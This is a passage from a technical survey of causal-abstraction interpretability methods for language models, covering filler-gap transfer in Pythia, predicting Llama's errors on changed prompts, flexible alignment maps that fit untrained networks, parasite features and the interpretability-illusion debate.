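| Runs in which the classes differ first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Runs in which verbs within a class differ first | 99% | 99% | 98% | 41% | 17% |

In the remaining runs, the two changes appeared together or at least one never appeared. A second learner moved smoothly from equal probabilities to each verb's true distribution, with no random variation from individual words. This learner seemed to learn classes first in 85% of runs.

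This happens because the two tests have different criteria. The test for classes requires only that verbs from different classes diverge more than verbs from the same class, however small the divergences are. The test for individual verbs requires an average divergence above 0.01. For example, if the divergence is 0.006 within a class and 0.012 between classes, the learner already passes the test for classes but not the test for individual verbs, even though it has been acquiring both together. A learner that reacts strongly to its first few words doesn't show this pattern, because chance differences between verbs exceed 0.01 almost immediately.

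These simulations show that the order Jian and Manning observed can't by itself distinguish abstraction from memorisation, and that the contrast with their counting baseline may reflect only how much a single observation changes each learner's predictions. The simulations don't show that GPT-2 memorises, and their values of $k$ don't translate directly to real text because they use artificial vocabularies.

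Jian and Manning's work does little to weaken the evidence from swaps, because they measured only the model's predictions and the simulated learners have no shared activations to swap. These learners would also fail the test with invented nouns. A learner that keeps separate counts for each word would have no record of which verbs follow a noun that had appeared only in captions, so it would choose between "is" and "are" at random.

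Houghton and Kapatsinski's second argument does concern swaps. In a network that stores everything about a word in one vector, what the word shares with its class may not be separable from what is specific to that word. The number direction could then be a common part of many individually learned nouns rather than a separately learned category. Studdiford and Misra hold a similar view and suggest that learning abstractions and learning from examples may not be so different. These arguments affect how we should describe the variable's origin, but the swaps still directly test whether the verb depends on it.

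### From one construction to another

Jian and Manning also found that GPT-2 began to handle relative clauses at a median of 950 steps for verbs like "speak" and 1,900 for verbs like "give". A model that learns a construction piece by piece could end up with several local rules for it, and more for related constructions. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether trained models use one mechanism for seven such constructions.

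In "I know who the man liked", nothing follows "liked" because "who" is already its object. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after "liked" the gap. The variable is whether the sentence has a filler that still needs a gap. If it does, the sentence can end after "liked", whereas "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so the verb still needs an object.

| Construction | With a filler | Next | Without a filler | Next |
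|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | . | I know that the man liked | him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | . | I wonder if the man liked | him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | ? | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | . | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
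| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | . | Actually, the man liked | the boy |

Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to learn a single direction at each layer and position of Pythia-1.4B. They trained it on all but one of the constructions and then ran swaps on the remaining one. They also varied whether the filler was a person or a thing, which changes "who" to "what" but shouldn't change the structure of the sentence.

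Two controls tested less interesting explanations. The first used subject-verb agreement over a similar distance. The second compared "Last night some man ran", which can end there, with "Yesterday that boy liked", which needs an object. It has the same expected next words as the real task but no filler, so it would detect a direction that only favours a full stop over "him".

Swaps worked significantly better on the left-out constructions than on either control, at every position in the sentence. The table shows the average log odds-ratios for swaps at four positions, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

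| Test sentences | Filler | "the" | "man" | "liked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructions used in training, same kind of filler | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| Left-out construction, same kind of filler | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Constructions used in training, other kind of filler | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Left-out construction, other kind of filler | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

At the verb, the intervention kept about 94% of its effect on a left-out construction. The model predicts the next word from this position, so the state there may hold something close to the answer. Earlier positions are further from the answer and so more informative about a shared variable. At those positions, the intervention kept between half and two thirds of its effect on left-out constructions.

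Changing the filler from a person to a thing weakened the swap at every position, and at the filler itself it weakened the swap more than changing the construction did. A variable that recorded only the presence of a filler would have worked equally well for people and things. At the verb, part of the loss may come from the answers, since the direction was trained on choices between a full stop and "him" and then tested on choices between a full stop and "it". The change in answers can't fully explain the loss at the filler, several words earlier, where the direction seems to depend partly on the particular word.

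The test was also less strict than it could have been, because Boguraev and colleagues fixed the direction in advance but not the layer. At each position, they reported the layer with the largest effect on the test sentences. They chose the layer for the controls in the same way, so the comparison is fair. Larger Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, gave similar results.

Boguraev and colleagues trained on one construction at a time and found that the mechanisms for some constructions transferred more readily than others. In a collection of 16,622 sentences from the web, they counted 504 relative clauses and 308 embedded questions but only 20 clefts and 6 pseudo-clefts. Directions trained on other constructions tended to work better on the rare ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions occur often enough for the model to develop robust mechanisms for them,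 and that it reuses these mechanisms for similar but rarer constructions.

Two constructions didn't fit this pattern. Topicalisation is rare but gained little from the other constructions, and relative clauses are the most common but transferred little to the others. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to the constructions' unusual grammar. This is plausible, and their regression finds more transfer between constructions that share grammatical features. But the explanation came after the result, and seven constructions provide little evidence to test it.

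Transfer was weakest across the boundary between clauses. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", directions learned from shorter sentences worked on the first few words, which look the same in both kinds of sentence. Their effect was small at "said" and gradually recovered by "liked". Boguraev and colleagues attribute the drop to the different kind of verb. The model's task also differs at "said", where it has to keep the filler for later because the gap doesn't come next, as it does at "liked". One direction may not work for both tasks.

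### Predicting errors on changed prompts

A located variable can also help to predict when a model will go wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, started from the idea that a model which answers familiar prompts by computing a variable should fail on changed prompts when it no longer computes or uses that variable. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks this with swaps. In the indirect object task, where the variable is the position of the right name, it works as follows:

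1. Use DAS on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly to find the subspace that holds the position, and fix this subspace.
2. Run the model on a changed prompt, such as a short story about Mary and John followed by a question about who receives the book. Record its answer and its state in the subspace.
3. Put that state into a familiar prompt with other names, such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to".
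4. Work out the answer that the causal model predicts. If the model answered "John", the second name, the familiar prompt should now lead to "Kristi".
5. Repeat this with many familiar prompts and count how often the prediction comes true.

If $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ are the familiar prompts, the score for the changed prompt $x$ is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{V \leftarrow V(x)}(b_i) = H_{V \leftarrow v(x)}(b_i)\right]$$

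where $V(x)$ is the network's state on the changed prompt and $v(x)$ is the value it should represent. A high score predicts that the answer to $x$ is right. The familiar prompts differ in everything except the swapped state, so a state that works in all of them doesn't depend on its surroundings.

Huang and colleagues allow $v(x)$ to come from either the model's own answer or the prompt. Working it out from the prompt requires a rule that already gives the correct answer, and one could simply use that rule to check the model's answer. If $v(x)$ comes from the model's answer, the method may miss consistent errors. A model that has learned the wrong country for a city may use that country in every familiar prompt, and its wrong answer would then get a high score.

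The second method, value probing, needs no swaps once researchers have located the variable. They train a linear classifier on the located subspace to tell the variable's values apart on familiar prompts, for example "first name" and "second name". On a changed prompt, the score is the probability that the classifier gives to its most likely value:

$$f(x) = \max_i\, p_i(x)$$

A state between the two values gets a low score. This takes less work, but a linear classifier can also give a very high score to a state unlike any in its training data.

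### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks and changed the prompts for each task in two ways. The table gives the model's accuracy before and after each change.

| Task | Variable | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Position of the right name | Chinese names (98% to 83%) | Reworded as a story and a question (98% to 71%) |
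| Price range | Whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one | Another currency symbol (96% to 91%) | Typing errors (96% to 80%) |
| Country of a city | The country | Labels in another language (90% to 86%) | Example cities all from one country (90% to 78%) |
| Multiple-choice exam | Position of the chosen option | "Alfa" and "Bravo" for A and B (65% to 60%) | An extra option that says A is correct (65% to 55%) |
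| Refusing questions about Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages (97% to 96%) | Reworded instructions (97% to 92%) |

They chose changes that lowered accuracy but left the task the same. The new prompts therefore differ from the ones they used to locate the variable, but not necessarily from Llama's training data, which surely included Chinese names and prices in pounds.

Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main alternatives to counterfactual simulation were the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its own output) and a probe trained at the last word of the prompt to recognise right answers. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes. The table shows six of the changes,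 with the best of several confidence measures for each.

| Change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Another currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Labels in another language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Example cities from one country | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| An extra option in the exam | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
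| Reworded Harry Potter instructions | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

In the price task, scores on familiar prompts were a poor guide to scores on new ones. The probe scored 0.955 on familiar prompts and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. After the currency symbol changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned cues to the right answer that held only for the original wording. Value probing was less consistent, scoring 0.777 after the currency change but 0.611 with Chinese names.

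Counterfactual simulation also needs a reliable way to read the model's answers. Llama's responses often contained reasoning about a price before the "yes" or "no". When Huang and colleagues scored the probabilities of the output words instead of extracting the decision, the result for the new currency fell from 0.856 to 0.624, slightly below the confidence score.

### Where the located variable predicts little

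Huang and colleagues report that confidence scores work better on tasks that rely mainly on memorised knowledge. The exam is the clearest example. Confidence scored 0.810 on familiar questions and counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, while counterfactual simulation led only slightly on questions with an extra option. Questions on law and algebra share little except their format, so the causal model covers only how Llama selects an option, not whether Llama has the knowledge to answer correctly. The city task fits the conclusion less well, because counterfactual simulation beat confidence by 0.924 to 0.836 on familiar prompts.

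In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to recognise balanced brackets from examples that fitted more than one rule. They could predict how the networks would behave on new kinds of input by observing attention patterns, without intervening. A successful prediction is therefore not enough to show that a feature causes the behaviour.

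Access to activations doesn't always help predict a model's behaviour. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a test in which one model had to judge whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Judges with tools for reading the other model's activations did no better than a judge that saw only the transcript. The tools were general, such as sparse autoencoders, and the test didn't involve swapping a variable that researchers had already located for a known task. The result therefore doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, but it is a reason not to extend their finding to open-ended behaviour.

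Huang and colleagues also found that sites with higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but this pattern did not hold when IIA was close to 1. Some sites in early layers had high IIA but predicted errors poorly on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early states easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the price task, for example, an early state might hold the price itself. Swapping it would change the answer as predicted, but Llama could represent the price correctly and still compare it incorrectly with the limits. When two sites have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues therefore recommend the one that better predicts the model's errors.

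## Ruling out results created by the search itself

A search such as DAS adjusts thousands of numbers until swaps produce the predicted answers. With enough freedom, those numbers can do part of the work that the hypothesis attributes to the network, and a high IIA is then weak evidence about the network. The freedom depends on the alignment map $\phi$, the function that translates activations into coordinates for the variables. A swap takes the coordinates for variable $X$ from the source and the rest from the base, then translates the result back:

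$$h' = \phi^{-1}\left(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_X,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

In DAS, $\phi$ only rotates the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows $\phi$ to be any reversible function.

### A map for every algorithm

In July 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction on $\phi$, any network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task. Some map exists for which every swap gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The proof needs five assumptions:

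| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| One can number all possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | True of all text, because a text is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary |
| Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer | Almost certain for a transformer with random initial weights, if it computes with unlimited precision |
| In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer | An output layer can be too narrow for this in theory, but rarely is in practice |
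| The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with a spare neuron in each layer | Likely for large networks and simple algorithms |
| The network answers every input correctly | Researchers seldom look for an algorithm in a network that can't do the task |

The network that adds three numbers shows why the proof works. Suppose the base is 1+2+3 and the source is 4+5+6. The two inputs produce different activations, so the map can give each input its own label and write that label into every coordinate. The base might become (0.1, 0.1) and the source (0.2, 0.2). If the first coordinate stands for $a+b$, its value of 0.2 on the source identifies the whole input, so $a+b$ must be 4+5=9.

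The swap produces (0.2, 0.1). No ordinary input has two different labels, so the map can translate this point into any activation, including one on which the network outputs 12. If the hypothesis were that the first coordinate holds only $a$, the map could instead translate the point into an activation on which the network outputs 9. Infinitely many activations produce each answer, so the map can use a different one for each point and stay reversible. The map is in effect a table of stored answers, one for each combination of inputs, so the memorisation now happens in the researcher's tool instead of the network.

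The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that a search can find it. Constructing the map takes complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm's answer for every combination. A search learns from a sample, so what it learns may not work on other inputs. Sutter and colleagues saw this limit when they looked for a variable that holds the first object's identity in the task with four objects. A flexible map reached an IIA above 99% on its 1,000 training examples. When it was trained on 1.28 million, its IIA stayed below 55% even on the training examples, apparently because the map was too small to store that many answers.

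### Perfect scores in untrained networks

For other variables, the search succeeded too easily. Sutter and colleagues used small reversible neural networks as maps and trained them as in DAS. On the task with four objects, linear maps gave the familiar pattern, in which the variables for the two matches are easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third. This pattern had seemed to show where the network keeps these variables, but it disappeared with the neural network maps, which gave almost perfect IIA in every layer. The most flexible of these maps also reached over 80% IIA in a network with random weights, which had never learned the task.

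For the indirect object task, Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the coordinates in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet with a flexible map, the swaps produced the predicted name essentially every time in untrained models of all four sizes. The trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task, could also be aligned, though less accurately than their untrained versions.

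These networks violate the theorem's last assumption because they don't answer correctly. They can fail on nearly every ordinary prompt and still have an IIA near 100%, because IIA measures only answers after a swap. Swapping an input with itself leaves the activation unchanged, so the network gives the same wrong answer as before, but a test set of random pairs contains few such cases.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It starts to learn the task at around step 3,000.

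| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy and comes close to perfect only in the fully trained model |
| Reversible network with 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Reversible network with 4 layers | Near-perfect for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network with 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |

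Sutter and colleagues repeated the flexible search on five other training runs of this model. In one run, the model had learned the task but the search found no alignment, which they attribute to poor tuning. Both failed and successful searches with a flexible map are therefore weak evidence about whether the model has the variable.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. The construction in the proof then fails, because a linear map can't send each combination of labels to an arbitrary location. But this reply assumes that networks store variables linearly. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear search may miss it, while a non-linear search may succeed whether or not the variable is there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

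The dilemma is more serious the more often non-linear variables occur. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that clearly use them. The direction of a vector gives the symbol and its length gives the position, so the same line in activation space represents a symbol at several positions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Some apparent cases may also come from a poor choice of variable. Othello-GPT seemed to need non-linear probes until Nanda and colleagues labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

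The dilemma already applies to published scores. In the 2025 competition on the *MIB* tasks, non-linear functions scored higher than DAS. Those gains could come from parts of the variables that DAS misses or from the functions themselves, and IIA alone can't show which.

### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

A linear map can also produce spurious results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The neuron records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect any output. A swap can still make the subject's gender appear to determine the number of the verb.

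Suppose that $g$ is the value of this neuron, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that the model outputs "are" when another coordinate, $n$, is above 0. Let $n$ be −0.5 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", since both are singular. The base activation $(g, n)$ is (−1, −0.5) and the source activation is (1, −0.5). A DAS swap along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (0, 0.5), so the model outputs "are". The two sentences differ only in gender, but the swap turns part of that difference into a change in number because the chosen direction lies halfway between the $g$ and $n$ axes.

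A rotation limits this effect, because it can change $n$ by at most half the distance between the two values of $g$, which is 1 in this example. If $n$ were −3, no DAS swap could change the verb. A general linear map can also stretch the space. For one variable, its swap has the form

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + v\left(w \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\right), \qquad w \cdot v = 1$$

where $w$ reads the difference between the inputs and $v$ is the direction in which the activation moves. DAS along a single direction requires $w$ and $v$ to be the same. With $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 3)$, the swap moves (−1, −3) to (1, 3), and the verb changes after all.

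A "parasite feature" links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always create one if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart, each group is compact, and the activations aren't too close to the point where the output changes. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

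They then created the gender effect in a real model, Pythia-1B, with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation and applies an unrestricted linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates. On held-out sentences, swapping one coordinate made the model's preference for a singular or plural verb depend strongly on the subject's gender. Ordinary DAS produced a weaker and less consistent effect.

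The carry in two-digit addition is a more worrying case than this rule for English, which nobody would propose. The carry had been hard to find with ordinary DAS, but the slightly more flexible map made the swaps work on held-out sums in Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher with only this result might have concluded that they had found the carry.

Further results suggest otherwise. Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. The same kind of map could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

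The remaining evidence comes from moving the activation across the two-dimensional plane and recording the model's answers. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular sentences already lay in the region where the model favoured singular verbs, and plural sentences lay in the plural region. Sums with and without a carry lay in the same neutral region, where the intervention didn't change the answer. The swap pushed them out of that region, in a direction perpendicular to the one that separated sums with a carry from sums without.

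This is strong evidence that the search created the link, but it doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable. The model may store a carry non-linearly, or it may compensate when researchers remove one copy. The next section covers compensation and the related problem of normally inactive directions. Checking for inactive directions won't catch every parasite feature, because the direction that steers the output can be active on ordinary inputs.

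### Requiring success on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem without restricting the map. They compare the theorem to an old philosophical argument that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They accept that even a very complicated map shows that the network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives control over the network. But such a map may explain very little, because an explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs, on loosely defined versions of the task, and after further training.

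Suppose a child learns from pictures of shapes and faces to judge whether two pairs show the same relation. If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the two results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. If it doesn't, the internal state that seemed to mean "same" had a narrower meaning. Huang and colleagues successfully predicted errors on changed prompts, and their result supports this approach because they used linear maps they had fixed beforehand.

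The best direct evidence comes from the indirect object task. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, the flexible map reached a perfect score even in the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The training and test sentences were different, but they used the same names. When the test used new names, the map no longer worked in the untrained model, so its perfect score had apparently depended on particular names. In the trained model, the flexible map still reached a perfect score with the new names, and the linear map did reasonably well.

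This result answers much of the objection from untrained networks, but it covers only one model and one kind of change, and it doesn't show which map best describes the trained model. Geiger and colleagues also overstate how hard the maps were to find. They write that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true for the first object's identity, but Sutter and colleagues did learn maps for the two matches and for the indirect object task.

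Parasite features are harder to exclude by testing on new inputs, because they rely on regularities that hold for those inputs too. A direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns will usually also separate nouns that weren't used in the search. A simpler test rules out the gender rule, which predicts that the unedited model will continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are", when it actually continues with "is". But the carry rule gives the right sum for every unedited prompt, so neither ordinary accuracy nor held-out sums reveal the problem.

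Requiring generalisation therefore makes part of the dilemma testable by experiment, but does not remove the dilemma. Researchers still have to decide how different the new inputs should be, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on the map to vary between systems and tasks.

### Reporting accuracy against complexity

Researchers can also report IIA for a range of maps, from simple to complex. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the complexity needed for a perfect score fell as the model learned the task. A single score from the eight-layer map would not have shown this change. The comparison is most useful when researchers also run every map on an untrained network, because the gap between the two networks' scores shows how much each map's score depends on training.

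But there is no accepted rule for how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or how many bits it takes to describe the probe together with its errors. Sutter and colleagues note that this debate was never settled. They find it intuitive to favour the linear map in the Pythia experiment, because its score follows the model's own accuracy, but say they can't justify this formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

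### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even if the researcher has chosen a reasonable map and new inputs confirm the result, another algorithm might pass the same test. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, who found that several algorithms can fit the same part of a network and that one algorithm can fit several different parts. The problem arises whether researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network or start with the important parts and then interpret them.

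Some of these alternatives are compatible. In the task with four objects, a causal model that computes only the first match is a less detailed version of the model that computes both matches, so both models can be true of the same network. Two claims about where a variable is stored can also both be true if the network copies it to two positions. The difficulty is greater when the algorithms are incompatible, such as sorting a list and counting its elements.

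Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an explanation, without first saying what the explanation is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they alter parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which gives new versions with the same interpretation. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own altered version than to those of the other network. If this happens in a share $p$ of comparisons, the score is

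$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

When two networks have the same interpretation, neither should be consistently closer, so $p$ is about one half and the score is about 1. If each network is always closer to its own altered versions, the score is 0.

One test of the congruity score used networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It included 100 networks for each of six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers gave little indication of which algorithm they used. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01.

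On the indirect object task, pairs of models within the Pythia family averaged 0.73, pairs within the GPT-2 family averaged 0.92, and pairs across the two families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that each family uses its own mechanism at every size examined. A few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva offer only a tentative explanation.

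The method narrows the problem of non-uniqueness but doesn't solve it. A high score shows that two networks probably work alike, but it doesn't show whether they sort or count. For a simple task, a researcher could compare the network with others built to use each algorithm, but that is rarely possible for a large language model. The method also requires knowing which parts are irrelevant to the task, and it measures similarity up to a linear transformation, so it relies on much the same assumption about linear information that the dilemma calls into question.

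### Controls for the search

The most direct control is an untrained network with the same architecture, tested with the same map, pairs and amount of search. If it scores as well as the trained network, the trained network's score is no evidence that training produced the variable. An equal score also doesn't show that the variable is absent. The small trained Pythia models scored lower than their untrained versions, probably because of the map.

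Researchers can use arbitrary labels to measure what the search can impose on a trained network. They keep the groups of inputs but replace the answers with unrelated words. For instance, an intervention that switches the subject from singular to plural might have to change the next word from "tree" to "seven". The model has no reason to use grammatical number for this choice, so any success comes from the search. Arora and colleagues adjusted for this effect when they compared DAS with probes.

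A wrong algorithm, such as the rule linking gender to verb number, tests the same ability with more natural answers. It should have as many variables as the real hypothesis and predict as many changed answers. Otherwise it may fail just because it is harder to fit, which would make the real hypothesis look better than it is.

Swapping random subspaces of the same size measures how much a swap achieves without a search. This comparison can't reveal overfitting, because random subspaces aren't fitted to data. Researchers therefore still need the test with arbitrary labels, even when the subspace they found does much better than random ones. Random subspaces are also the right comparison when researchers remove a subspace to see whether the network needs it, as in the carry experiment.

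Finally, the test data must differ from the search data in whatever the map could memorise. For the indirect object task, that means different names as well as different sentences. Choosing the layer, the size of the subspace and the best of several training runs is also part of the search, so the researcher should make those choices on a second set of inputs and use a third, with new names again, only for the final score.

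## Ruling out effects of unnatural activations and of compensation

A swap can pass all these controls and still mislead, because it often creates an activation that no ordinary input produces. The model may then respond through a pathway it doesn't normally use, so the swap succeeds even though the model never relies on the swapped direction. Researchers can also overlook a component that the model does rely on, because when they change it, other components may compensate and keep the answer the same.

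### A swap through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an unused route can open with a network of three hidden units. In a version of their example, the network turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and computes

$$y = 1 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and $h_1$ carries the input's value to the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input but would change the output if it took another value. The unit $h_3$ is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output.

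Let the base be $x=1$ and the source $x=-1$, so that a swap of the input's value should change the output from 1 to −1. A researcher who swaps along the direction $v = (0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gets

$$h' = (1,0,1) + \big[(-2,0,-2)\cdot v\big]\,v = (1,0,1) + (0,-1,-1) = (1,-1,0)$$

The output is now 1 − 2 = −1, as predicted, although the swap did not change $h_1$. The swap got the difference between the inputs from $h_3$ and wrote half of that difference into $h_2$.

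| Part swapped | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ and $h_3$ together | (1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| The direction $(0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (1, −1, 0) | −1 |

Swapping $h_2$ and $h_3$ together has no effect, even though the successful direction lies entirely within those two units. Swapping both units copies the source's real value of $h_2$, which is 0, while swapping only along the direction gives $h_2$ a value that it otherwise never has.

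### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the layer 8 feedforward block of GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object task. Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task, but it lies between the attention heads that compute the position of the right name and those that use this position to copy the name. The block expands each vector to 3,072 hidden numbers and maps these back to the 768 of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions are disconnected.

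They used DAS to find a single direction in the block's hidden activations, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one each swap removed:

$$\text{share removed} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the swap}}{\text{logit difference before it}}$$

At 100% the two names are level on average, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong one.

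| Part swapped | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(Later layers read every direction of the residual stream. For that column, the disconnected part is what the three main name-fetching heads can't read when they decide where to attend.)

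The block behaves like the three-unit network. Most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the original answer. Overfitting to particular sentences can't explain this, because Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block has learned.

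They expect such directions in any feedforward block that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block receives the information even if it doesn't use it, so its hidden activations differ between the two kinds of input. Another hidden direction can write whatever the later component reads. A search optimized for successful swaps can then combine these two directions into one.

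In the larger GPT-2 XL, they found directions that made the model name another landmark's city, such as Rome for the Eiffel Tower. The effect again vanished without the disconnected part. They also showed that making a small change to one block's weights, a common way to edit facts, is nearly equivalent to changing activations along such a direction. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that didn't seem to store it.

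### Artefact or distributed code

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" for these results. They argue that a network's activations vary in many directions, and that nothing forces this variation to avoid directions that later layers ignore. A genuine distributed code can therefore have a disconnected part too. Even the direction of $h_1$ in the small network has one:

$$(1,0,0) = (0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0) + (0.8,\ -0.4,\ 0)$$

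The last vector has no effect on the output, because 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing this vector leaves only 20% of the swap's effect, so the test would reject the one direction that everyone accepts.

Wu and colleagues get 20% because their calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues do, restores the full effect. But rescaling also restores the full effect for $(0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, because this network has a single output and only one direction can influence it. The test therefore can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one here, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the example but not their 20% figure. In GPT-2, the block writes 768 numbers instead of one, and the test gives clearly different results for the block and the residual stream.

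Their other argument concerns the choice of coordinates. If $p = (h_2+h_3)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (h_3-h_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the output of the same network is

$$y = h_1 + \sqrt{2}\,p - \sqrt{2}\,q = x + x - x$$

On this description, $p$ carries the input and $q$ cancels it. The swap changes $p$ but not $q$, which reveals a contribution that is normally hidden. Wu and colleagues regard this as a discovery about the network's structure.

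Makelov and colleagues accept both descriptions of the small network but find cancellation less plausible in GPT-2. Strong contributions seem unlikely to cancel almost exactly very often, and the same explanation would have to hold for every block between the two sets of heads. The success with random weights also suggests that the direction comes from linear algebra, not training. They assume that a feedforward block is a meaningful unit of explanation, and they admit that the true mechanism has no settled definition.

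The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. The swap in the block removed nearly half of the logit difference but changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any structure. They add that the share removed exaggerates the effect when the model barely prefers the right name before the swap. However, GPT-2 normally prefers the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, so removing nearly half of the difference is a substantial change. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger, because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts and may not work for any others.

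Both groups find the name's position in the residual stream after layer 8, and both conclude that the feedforward block plays little part in carrying it. They disagree about how to describe a direction that has an effect only when a swap separates two parts that normally cancel. Such a direction can be used to control the model, but a successful swap along it is not enough evidence that the model uses it to answer ordinary prompts.

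### Measuring how far a swap departs from natural activations

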